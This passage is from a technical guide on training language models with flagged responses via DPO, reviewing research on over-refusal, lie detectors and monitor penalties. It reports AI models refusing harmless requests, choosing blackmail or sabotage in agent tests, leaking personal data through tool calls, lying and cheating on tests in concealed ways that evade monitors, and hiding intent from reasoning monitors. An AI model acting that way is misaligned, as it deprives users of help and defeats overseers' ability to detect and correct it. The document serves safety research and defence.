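Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, show how to make look-alikes in bulk. They replace the harmful phrases in a prompt with labelled gaps, such as "illicit substance", then fill the gaps with harmless terms. Some of the resulting prompts allow a full answer, while others need a useful answer that withholds certain details. The results need human review. Safety experts who checked a sample agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless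 label, it was often because the softened prompt still read as harmful.

Finally, the team should cap the share of flagged pairs. Flagged conversations are unusual, and a dataset made mostly of them trains the model as if most requests went wrong. With a cap of 10%, for example, using 675 confirmed pairs requires a dataset of at least 6,750 pairs. The best share depends on the model and the fault, so it is worth comparing two or three different shares.

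### Three partners for one flagged response

Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" The chatbot replies, "Yes, ibuprofen works well for back pain. Take it with food." A reviewer flags the reply because warfarin thins the blood and ibuprofen increases the risk of serious bleeding. The team could pair it with any of these:

| Partner | Text | What the pair would teach |
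|---|---|---|
| Good partner | "Avoid ibuprofen unless your doctor has approved it, because with warfarin it can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice, but ask your pharmacist about the dose." | Check for interactions between drugs, and offer an alternative |
| Blanket refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with medical questions." | Refuse questions about medicines, including harmless ones |
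| Unrelated answer | A long guide to stretches and posture from another model, with headings and no mention of either drug | Write longer answers with headings, in the other model's style |

All three partners are safer than the flagged reply, so a rater might prefer any of them to it, but only the good partner differs from it only in the fault. A suitable look-alike would use the same question from someone who takes vitamin D, with a direct answer chosen over a refusal.

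A refusal can still be the right response to pair with a flagged one when the request has no acceptable answer. The refusal should then identify the problem and, where possible, offer a safe alternative.

### Evidence on choosing partners

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared sources of safety pairs on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran DPO with responses to the same 10,000 prompts, then measured how often attack prompts drew a fully harmful answer. The safest models came from pairs in which the model had written both responses and a reward model had picked the better one. Using a stronger model's answer as the chosen response and the model's own as the rejected one gave the worst results. Pairing human-chosen answers from the original dataset with the model's own also did worse than using only the model's responses.

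These choices made almost no difference on general benchmarks, so a team that tested only general ability would have missed the problem. One sign of it was the training loss, which fell almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses. A simple classifier could also easily tell those chosen responses from the rejected ones, so the model could apparently lower the loss by learning a writing style. Each safety test used only 100 responses, so small differences between methods mean little.

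*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of getting chosen responses for safety pairs. One used human-written refusals. The other, which the developers adopted, used a system prompt to make the model write the refusals itself.

For faults other than harm, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested partners that revise the rejected response as little as possible. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts and measured the change on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers. The table shows the average change in points with ordinary DPO:

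| Chosen response | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the rejected response | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, written separately | −6.9 | −4.4 |
| The better of two responses from the model in training | +0.6 | +2.7 |

Revisions did far better than separate answers, although the same strong model wrote both. But overall, revisions did no better than choosing between two of the trained model's own responses. They did better only with a different loss, which explicitly raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's; the gains were then 2.9 and 4.4 points.

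Likelihood displacement may explain the mixed result under DPO, because a light revision resembles the text it corrects. The two responses in a pair should therefore differ clearly in meaning, even if they differ only in the fault. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a 300-word answer is probably not enough, while rewriting the whole passage about the drug interaction gives the model a larger difference to learn from. The similarity scores described in the previous section can identify risky pairs before training.

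Careful selection can also make up for a small dataset. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), 24.0% of attacks that try to suppress refusals succeeded against a small Qwen model after DPO on 1,000 high-quality pairs, compared with 25.0% after DPO on 5,000 pairs from the full dataset. These are single runs, so the two results are best read as equal, but a reviewer could read the smaller set in a fifth of the time.

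### When refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the harmless parts of harmful prompts. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Training the model to refuse the request also links those phrases to refusal.

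To test this, they used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training prompt. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally. Before training, a Llama 3 model with its safety training removed refused 4% of the cleaned prompts. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Giving harmless examples 80% of the weight in the loss reduced the refusal rate only to 71%. Limiting the share of refusals is therefore not enough to prevent the model from refusing harmless prompts if the harmless data looks nothing like the harmful data.

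Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned prompts as training data, with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these look-alikes with about 22,000 general instructions:

| Result for the Llama 3 model | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
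| Database queries refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The look-alikes prevented the absurd refusals of math problems but slightly reduced safety. They only partly solved the harder problem in the last row. The study used SFT and reinforcement learning, and it identified refusals by keywords, so these percentages can't be used to predict what DPO would do.

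*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the problem further back, to pretraining, when models learn to treat prompts that only seem toxic much like prompts that are toxic, so training on one kind affects the other. Both explanations support choosing look-alikes that are close to the flagged prompts.

DPO can reduce over-refusal as well as cause it. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model fine-tuned on expert-checked Hausa data refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test.

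Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger experiment with prompts in up to 60 languages. They fine-tuned models on refusals and helpful answers, then ran DPO on pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model. Each cell shows the percentage before training, after SFT and after DPO:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
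| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 |

DPO lowered refusals of the look-alikes for all three models. But on OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal (last column), it increased refusals for Apertus and Olmo. The researchers' judge model classified about 20% of OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so some of these refusals may be correct, but Olmo's 23-point rise is too large to be explained by harmful prompts alone. A team that makes its look-alikes with one method should test over-refusal on prompts from another source.

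A model can be safe without frequently refusing harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each answered about 0.4% of translated harmful requests in one test, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless requests that resembled them, while Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5%.

### Knowledge the model stops expressing

A model that refuses to answer a question may still have the answer. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur et al., 2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared their answers with those of real respondents. When a model refused, the paper looked at the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers at that moment.

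On 29 questions about sensitive topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance, these hidden answers were closer to the survey averages than the answers the models gave freely. The hidden answers scored 0.718 and the freely given ones 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an "alignment veto" because the model has formed a fairly accurate answer but training stops the model from giving it.

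The share of sensitive questions that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model refused rose from 9.3% after SFT to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.599 to 0.670 after DPO and then hardly changed, so training increased refusals without damaging the model's knowledge.

The evidence that DPO itself causes the suppression is weaker. In Tulu-3-8B, Zahraei and colleagues found an internal feature that was active on 28.6% of the sensitive questions and none of the ordinary ones. Switching it off changed the model's predicted answers only on sensitive questions. This effect was already present after DPO, before the final stage of training, so it arose during DPO or earlier, but the result doesn't show which training pairs produced it. The average effect was statistically clear, but it was positive in only 16 of 30 repetitions, and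 the feature did not carry over to OLMo or Llama.

If a team flags offensive answers about a religion and pairs each one with a refusal, the model may still stop answering factual questions about that religion. The look-alikes should therefore include sensitive questions with factual answers, and reviewers from the affected groups should help write them. This suppression is avoidable, since GPT-5 refused sensitive questions at almost the same rate as ordinary ones and had the highest accuracy on the sensitive ones.

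### When the correction stays too narrow

A correction can also fix the flagged cases without changing similar behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests where they acted as agents using software tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the models' safety training had used ordinary chats without tools, and they think this gap was largely responsible for the behaviour.

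They first tried the obvious correction, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. These are the rates of misaligned actions after several kinds of training:

| Added training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas, with good actions | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 3% |
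| A set of such dilemmas about three times as large | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite of each answer | 19% |

The advice data did not resemble the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Although this dataset was 28 times smaller than the large set of dilemmas, training on it gave the same result on the test and a better one on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The last row shows how much depended on the answers themselves. In the full version, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles as closely as possible.

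Most of these experiments used SFT, although the researchers report similar effects with reinforcement learning. If the same holds for DPO, the chosen response paired with a flagged one should briefly explain why the flagged behaviour was wrong. This makes the chosen response longer, so the team should also add look-alike prompts whose chosen responses are short and direct.

Tool use needs its own preference pairs because models sometimes refuse a harmful request in their text while carrying it out through a tool, as *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports. In one pattern, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply but sent the real personal data in the tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that a model's tool behaviour didn't match its chat refusals for up to 66% of the requests it had refused.

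Adding more text refusals is not a dependable remedy. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes fine-tuning several models on 80 text refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which contained a tool call. Two models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, and another produced repeated tool-call tokens. The paper concludes that this training does not reliably control tool calls.

If a flagged response includes an action, the rejected side of the pair should contain that action and the chosen side a safe one. DPO can work with such data. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), DPO made agents safer, and 84% of the improvement survived further DPO for helpfulness. The pairs should also cover several tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports that agents learned safe and unsafe behaviour about equally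 easily on the training tasks, but had much more difficulty transferring the safe behaviour to new tasks.

Even thousands of well-made pairs may correct only the faults shown in their rejected responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model with reinforcement learning and listed 20 bad habits that its reward model had encouraged, such as asking several questions at once. They built about 15,000 pairs in which a good response with none of these habits was preferred to a response with at least one, and retrained the reward model on them. In the next run, the counselling model developed mostly different bad habits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell.

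That experiment corrected a reward model, and the counselling model's training could keep searching it for weaknesses. DPO on a fixed dataset involves no such search, so the effect may be smaller. Repeated rounds of DPO with fresh responses and the same judge are closer to the experiment's conditions, and a team that uses them should collect new flags after each round.

### Why flagged text is riskier in supervised training

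DPO makes a rejected response less likely, but SFT has no rejected side, so the model learns to imitate any flagged response in an SFT file. Adding a warning to the flagged text doesn't make it safe for SFT, because the model learns to write the warning and the flagged text together.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this with Llama-3.2-3B and insecure code. One version of the training data presented the code as correct, and another surrounded it with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The table shows how often the models then wrote insecure code for new requests:

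| Training data | Insecure code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made little difference. Every response from the model trained on them also included the warning, so it had learned the whole pattern.

The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title's claim that warning-framed data "teaches what it warns against". All of its rates are multiples of one in thirty, which suggests about 30 test responses per condition. With samples that small, the results are compatible with warnings reducing insecure code by as much as 27 percentage points. The higher rate after training on descriptions could also be due to chance. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of fault, and it did not include DPO.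 The main measure also counts insecure code as a failure whether or not it is marked "DO NOT USE", although a user is better off with the warning than without it.

The context around bad examples can strongly affect what a model learns from them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system prompt during training that asked for the unwanted trait, then removed it for testing. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

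An important limit of the method for flagged data is that it may not remove the fault itself. When Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, adding a prompt that described a malicious assistant greatly reduced harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. But the models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was absent.

Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), recommends choosing a prompt that strongly brings out the bad trait in the model before training, while affecting the wanted traits as little as possible. This could help a team that has to train on mixed data, but a team that can identify its flagged responses can simply keep them out of SFT.

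Flagged responses can still get into the SFT data by accident. In a saved conversation, the assistant may give a flagged answer, receive a complaint and then correct itself. Many SFT programs train on every assistant message in a conversation, so they would raise the probability of the flagged answer along with the correction. The team can avoid this by computing the loss only on the corrected message.

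Unflagged data carries some of the same risk. At the 3.4% rate in the earlier example, 50,000 unflagged responses would contain about 1,700 bad ones, and SFT would train the model to imitate all of them. DPO would also train the model to imitate bad chosen responses if its loss includes a supervised term. If reviewers have time to check only part of the data, they should start with the responses that the model will learn to imitate.

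## Whether penalising flagged behaviour removes it or hides it

A flag marks a fault that somebody noticed. Using flagged responses as negatives makes those faults less likely, but raters miss other faults, and a few of these end up in the chosen responses. If a fault has an obvious form and a subtle one, training could replace the obvious form with the subtle one, and the number of flags would fall just as it would if the fault had been removed.

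Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contain a false claim. Eighty of the claims are obvious, and flags catch 80% of them. Twenty are subtle, and flags catch 30%. That gives 70 flags. After training, flagging with the same catch rates finds only 24 false claims per 1,000 responses. The model may now make about 34 false claims in the same mix as before, or 80 that are all subtle, since either would produce about 24 flags.

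Training hides a fault rather than removing it only if the flags miss one form of the fault more often than another, the model can produce that form, and training gives it enough chances to find it. The often-missed form must also have some advantage, such as higher ratings from people who don't notice the problem. Without that advantage, flags still discourage subtle faults, but more weakly. For example, a response with a subtle fault that is flagged 30% of the time is still rejected more often than a good response that is mistakenly flagged 5% of the time.

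None of this requires the model to intend to hide anything. The booking chatbot that switched to a new harmful tactic after filtering met all these conditions, but it learned from repeated rounds of fresh feedback, which a fixed DPO dataset doesn't provide.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran the closest test with DPO in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a filtering fault. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one says everything has been normal. A response counted as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the facts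 in the conversation.

The researchers used 5% of the data to train a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They then labelled the remaining pairs with a formula that imitates raters who like a lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as about 5%, which doesn't follow from the scores it states.)

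They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these labels in two ways. One was SFT on the chosen responses followed by DPO, with a small supervised term and light label smoothing in the loss. The other was GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method in which the model wrote eight responses to each prompt and a reward model trained on the same labels scored them. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' responses were deceptive. The table shows the original model and three of the trained ones:

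| Training | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive responses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |

Across all the runs, DPO's deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed under 25% at realistic detector accuracy. GRPO's rate jumped above 85% once the detector missed too many lies. The paper puts this jump at different points between 60% and 75% of lies detected.

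A rate of 25% is not low, and it is slightly above the original model's. The original model lied mostly in odd cases, such as when the background facts included outsiders forcing the assistant to lie. So the experiment shows that DPO on imperfect flags did little harm, but not that it made the model honest.

### Exploration, accuracy and closeness to the reference

Both methods used the same labels, so the difference comes from how they used them. With a detector that catches 60% of lies, a lie is the chosen response in only about a third of the pairs. A model that learns the general trend will mostly tell the truth, and to gain from lying it has to learn which lies the detector misses.

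If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 2 − 3*t*, which equals the truth's score of 1 when *t* is one third. The detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, so the average lie there earned 0.29, much less than the truth. Yet the GRPO model lied in 93% of its responses. Almost all of those responses scored below the detector's threshold, so the model had moved to lies that earned much more than average.

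GRPO could find them because it repeatedly generated new responses and trained on their scores. DPO used one pair of responses to each question, both written by other models, and never scored the model's own responses. Exploration can find a rewarded fault quickly. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model started cheating on programming problems after only about 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and it then did so 79% of the time.

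A better detector helps because it leaves fewer successful lies to learn from. But when Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a reward model that predicted more precisely which lies would get past the detector, the detector had to be more accurate to keep the trained model honest.

Staying close to the reference model also mattered for GRPO, because the reference model rarely lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the researchers raised beta, but about 90% of responses were undetected lies when beta was below 0.05. Beta made no significant difference to DPO. In a test with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, DPO's deception rate stayed below 10% even when beta was very low.

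The researchers also tried GRPO without expert review. In the main experiment, an expert reviewed every flag, so a truthful response that triggered the detector kept its good score. Without review, that response was penalised as if it were deceptive. Skipping review would save 48,600 expert reviews in a typical setup, and it worked about as well for most detectors. But deception rose again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, because a detector that caught that many also flagged many truthful responses. The result is preliminary, and one run accounts for much of the rise, but it is another reason to have people confirm flags before using them as labels.

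The study's setup was heavily simplified. A formula replaced the raters, every pair contained exactly one lie, and the test questions resembled the training questions. The scores did not measure how useful a response was. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the starting model had already been trained for honesty. Results may be better or worse with larger models. The detector worked slightly better on them, but Cundy and Gleave expect reward models at that scale to need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed.

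### When concealment pays

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when a penalty leads to concealment. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, treats training as a form of selection, like that of an immune system, which can favour the tumour cells it doesn't recognise by destroying the ones it does.

In the model, an AI agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task. It can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a concealed way, which means any way that the monitor detects less often. The penalty withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. If cheating costs *k*, concealment costs a further *c*, and the monitor detects open and concealed cheating with probabilities *d_O* and *d_K*, the payoffs are

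$$u_{\text{open}} = 1 - d_O - k, \qquad u_{\text{concealed}} = 1 - d_K - c - k$$

For illustration, we can assume detection rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and effort of 0.1 for concealment, 0.05 for cheating and 0.2 for honest work on a solvable task.

| Action | Before any penalty | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
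| Honest attempt at an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.15 |

Before the penalty, open cheating earns the highest reward on every task. With the penalty, honest work earns the most on solvable tasks, but concealed cheating earns the most on impossible ones, with a reward of 0.55. For concealed cheating to earn less than giving up, the monitor would have to catch more than 85% of it.

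An agent often can't tell whether a task is impossible. With these numbers, concealed cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work whenever the agent thinks the chance that a task is impossible is above 31%. Concealment can therefore spread to difficult tasks that the agent could have solved. For a chatbot, the equivalent of an impossible task might be a booking through a broken tool or a question it doesn't know the answer to.

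Concealment may also take time to appear. In Hochberg's model, the delay grows with the logarithm of how rare concealed cheating is at the start. If 1 in 10,000 cheating attempts is concealed instead of 1 in 100, the delay only doubles. A fall in flags soon after training starts is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour has gone.

Removing the reward for both detected and undetected cheating avoids the problem, because neither then has any benefit to outweigh its drawbacks. For example, a coding agent at OpenAI found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of its training environments. The cheating rate fell sharply after staff fixed the bugs that allowed them.

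DPO rewards a concealed fault when the response containing it is labelled as chosen. Removing that reward requires checking chosen responses with methods that don't depend on the flags, such as running the code, looking up the claim or confirming that the booking exists. Nobody can verify every chosen response, but each bad one that a reviewer removes reduces the reward for concealment.

Another option in Hochberg's model is to reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. With the numbers above, the reward for an honest report must exceed 0.55 to beat concealed cheating. Someone must also check a sample of reports, or the agent will start giving up on solvable tasks. In simulations of a single network, reports often failed to replace concealed cheating when the reward for them began at the same time as the penalty. Rewarding them from the start of training, before the penalty,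 prevented this in nearly all runs. A DPO team can do something similar by including, from the first round, pairs in which "I couldn't complete the booking" is preferred to a false confirmation.

### Comparing two monitors

Hochberg also proposes a way to tell removal from concealment, which is to compare the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the independent monitor is better at detecting concealed cheating, the gap between their flag rates is

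$$(d'_K - d_K)\,\kappa$$

where *d′_K* is the independent monitor's detection rate for concealed cheating and κ is the share of episodes that contain it. Suppose the training monitor catches 30% of concealed cheating, the independent one catches 80%, and 10% of episodes contain it. The monitors then flag 3% and 8% of episodes, a gap of 5 percentage points. If training has removed all cheating, the gap is zero.

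The formula assumes that neither monitor flags honest work and that both are equally good at catching open cheating. An independent monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest responses would produce the same gap with no cheating, so a team has to measure both error rates first, on examples that people have checked. The comparison also misses any fault that neither monitor detects.

Hochberg's reanalysis of an earlier study, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, shows that a low detector score can be weak evidence that penalising a behaviour has removed it. The earlier study rewarded language models for passing a visible programming test and penalised them when a deception detector reacted to their internal activations. Of 266 training runs, 119 ended with a low detector score, but in 75 of those the model passed the visible test much more often than it passed the full set of tests. A second check ran the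 same detector on the original model as it read the trained model's answers. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 still had this problem.

The same data also include evidence for penalties. The share of runs with a very large gap between visible and full test results fell from 72% without a penalty to 53%, 34% and 14% as the penalty grew. Penalties were therefore associated with better behaviour overall, even though the detector scores were a poor guide to which models had improved. None of this tests Hochberg's formulas directly, because nobody has measured the costs and detection rates they depend on in a real language model.

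### One fixed dataset or repeated rounds

Some of Hochberg's assumptions don't hold for DPO on a fixed dataset. The model doesn't try new behaviour during training and get rewarded or penalised for it, so it can't search for faults that escape the flags. It can learn a concealed fault only from examples in the data or as a side effect of training, such as likelihood displacement, and training doesn't direct that displacement towards faults the flags miss.

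DPO can still reward concealed faults. If raters prefer confident false answers and the flags miss many of them, the model can learn to give such answers. Training on a fixed dataset limits the search for new faults, but it doesn't protect the model from bad labels.

The missing assumptions hold again when a team samples new responses from the trained model, flags them with the same detector and trains again. Each round can produce new behaviour, and training then favours whatever the detector doesn't flag. Online DPO does this continuously, so Cundy and Gleave's reassuring result for DPO may not apply to it. They attribute that result to the source of the responses, which in online DPO is the model being trained.

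A simple calculation shows how repeated rounds can go wrong. Of 1,000 initial responses, 900 are good, 99 have an open fault and one has a concealed fault. The detector flags 90% of open faults, 30% of concealed faults and 5% of good responses. In each round, the model learns to reproduce the mix of responses that passed. The table compares the results when raters choose faulty responses no more often than good ones with the results when they choose them twice as often.

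| Faults per 1,000 responses | Start | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faults, if raters like them no more than good answers | 100 | 0.6 | 0.05 | Almost none |
| Open faults, if raters choose them twice as often | 99 | 1 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Concealed faults, if raters choose them twice as often | 1 | 4 | 51 | 722 |

Even a weak detector removes nearly all faults that have no appeal. If the faults do appeal to some people, the first three rounds look successful, with the total falling from 100 to about 5, but concealed faults then become the majority. Real training is much messier, and a team would probably notice the problem before the twentieth round. Still, the calculation suggests that teams should worry most about flagged faults that some people like, such as flattery and false reports of success, and should be especially careful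 about using the same detector for them in every round.

### Whether DPO removes a behaviour inside the network

A model can also stop showing a behaviour while keeping the ability to produce it. The behaviour really has become rarer, so this differs from concealment, but the retained ability affects how long the improvement is likely to last.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of GPT-2 Medium, a small early language model, before and after DPO. They trained it on pairs, drawn from a set of 24,576, in which an ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence was preferred to a toxic one. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic output, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with little loss of fluency.

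In each layer of such a model, thousands of units called neurons each add a fixed pattern to the model's internal state, more strongly when the neuron is more active. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose patterns promoted insults and obscenities. DPO barely changed those patterns. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The toxic neurons became less active because many small changes elsewhere in the network had moved its internal state away from the region that triggered them. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic behaviour without removing it, and they were able to restore it.

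In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) dispute part of this explanation. They studied GPT-2 Medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. This reproduced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

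The rest of the effect was spread across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons shifted in a direction that reduced toxicity, the others shifted the opposite way, and the small net difference made the output less toxic. Some of the helpful shifts came from neurons that promote the opposite of toxic language. When Yang and colleagues copied the activity of all the neurons that had shifted in the helpful direction, toxicity fell more than under DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two.

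Both papers report that DPO barely changes the weights. Yang and colleagues also found a similarity of 0.99 between the weights before and after DPO. The papers differ on whether a few neurons or nearly all of them account for the effect. A widely spread change may be harder to undo by accident than one that depends on a few neurons, but neither paper tests this.

Small weight changes don't prove that an ability remains, since many small changes can add up to a large one. The restored toxicity in GPT-2 Medium is better evidence, although it comes from one small model and one kind of behaviour. A team should assume that a corrected fault could return after further fine-tuning or under unusual prompts, and test under both conditions before release.

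### Should flags be used in training at all?

Some people argue that developers should never train on the signals they use to detect misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, accepts training on a model's final output but not on its reasoning or on any technique for analysing how it reached that output. He argues that training on such a technique teaches the model to defeat it, so the developer loses the technique when it is most needed. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, goes further and objects to training on human ratings of output, because ratings also reward bad behaviour that looks good.

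OpenAI reportedly follows a version of this rule for one set of monitors. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a layered system that begins with probes of a model's internal activations and ends with a human response. According to Hochberg, samples that these monitors flag keep their rewards in reinforcement learning and stay in the training data, because penalising them could select for concealment. The drawback is that the model goes on learning from some behaviour that OpenAI has reason to think is bad. OpenAI still uses some other oversight in training. It is expanding the graders that judge whether and how a model completed a task, and these reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

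The opposing view is that all training relies on imperfect signals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that reviews the dispute, quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but forbid training on its internal workings. He thinks the answer depends on facts that researchers have yet to establish. The essay tentatively favours training on some signals, if they are strong and varied, and keeping others for evaluation.

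Cundy and Gleave consider lie detectors safest to use in labelling when the detector catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data, the training method involves little exploration, the model stays close to an honest reference, and a separate monitor checks whether the model has adapted. Hochberg adds that if a penalty is unavoidable, it should be based on several monitors that use different evidence.

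Experiments support parts of both positions. In one that Hochberg and the essay both cite, OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor of its written reasoning caught it cheating. Limited training made the model more capable and better behaved, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intent. In another from Hochberg's review, Anthropic used a classifier to penalise cheating on programming tasks. This stopped the cheating and its spread to other kinds of misbehaviour, but the cheating was blatant and easy to detect.

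Refusing to train on any flags would be excessive for a team using DPO. A reviewer's objection to a response is ordinary preference data, and rejecting all such data would rule out most of what DPO is for. The case for refusing is stronger when the flags come from a detector that the team also relies on to check the finished model. Once a detector has helped to label the pairs, a low flag rate from it is much weaker evidence about the model.

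The practical compromise is to keep a whole source of flags out of training and use it for evaluation. Holding back a random fifth of one classifier's flags isn't enough, because the classifier misses the same kinds of behaviour in both sets. For example, the team could build pairs from user flags and one classifier's flags, then evaluate with a second classifier and regular expert review of random responses.

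The team should also avoid using the reserved source to decide which checkpoint to release. Choosing among five checkpoints applies far less optimisation pressure against a detector than thousands of training steps do, but a team that uses the detector to choose after every round will gradually favour models that it fails to catch. If the team has to use the reserved source to fix a problem, it should find a new one before the next round.

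## Testing the trained model before release

A lower flag rate after training doesn't show which part of the training lowered it, or what else changed. To find out, a team needs several trained models to compare, a range of test prompts, and judges that played no part in labelling the data. It should also write down in advance which results would stop the release. OpenAI had encouraging numbers for its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

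### Comparison runs

Four models are enough to separate the main causes. These results are invented:

| Model | Responses with the flagged fault | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8% | 4% |
| SFT on the chosen responses alone | 5% | 4% |
| DPO without the flagged pairs | 6% | 5% |
| DPO with the flagged pairs | 2% | 11% |

Comparing the two DPO models shows that the flagged pairs cut the fault rate from 6% to 2% but more than doubled needless refusals. The ordinary pairs had little effect on either measure. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the fault rate only to 5%, so the rejected responses contributed too. If SFT alone had reached 2%, the team could have skipped DPO.

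Both DPO runs need the same number of pairs and updates, so the team should replace the flagged pairs with ordinary ones instead of removing them. An optional fifth run keeps the flagged prompts and their chosen responses but replaces each flagged response with an ordinary weaker one. If this run works equally well, the flagged text itself was unnecessary.

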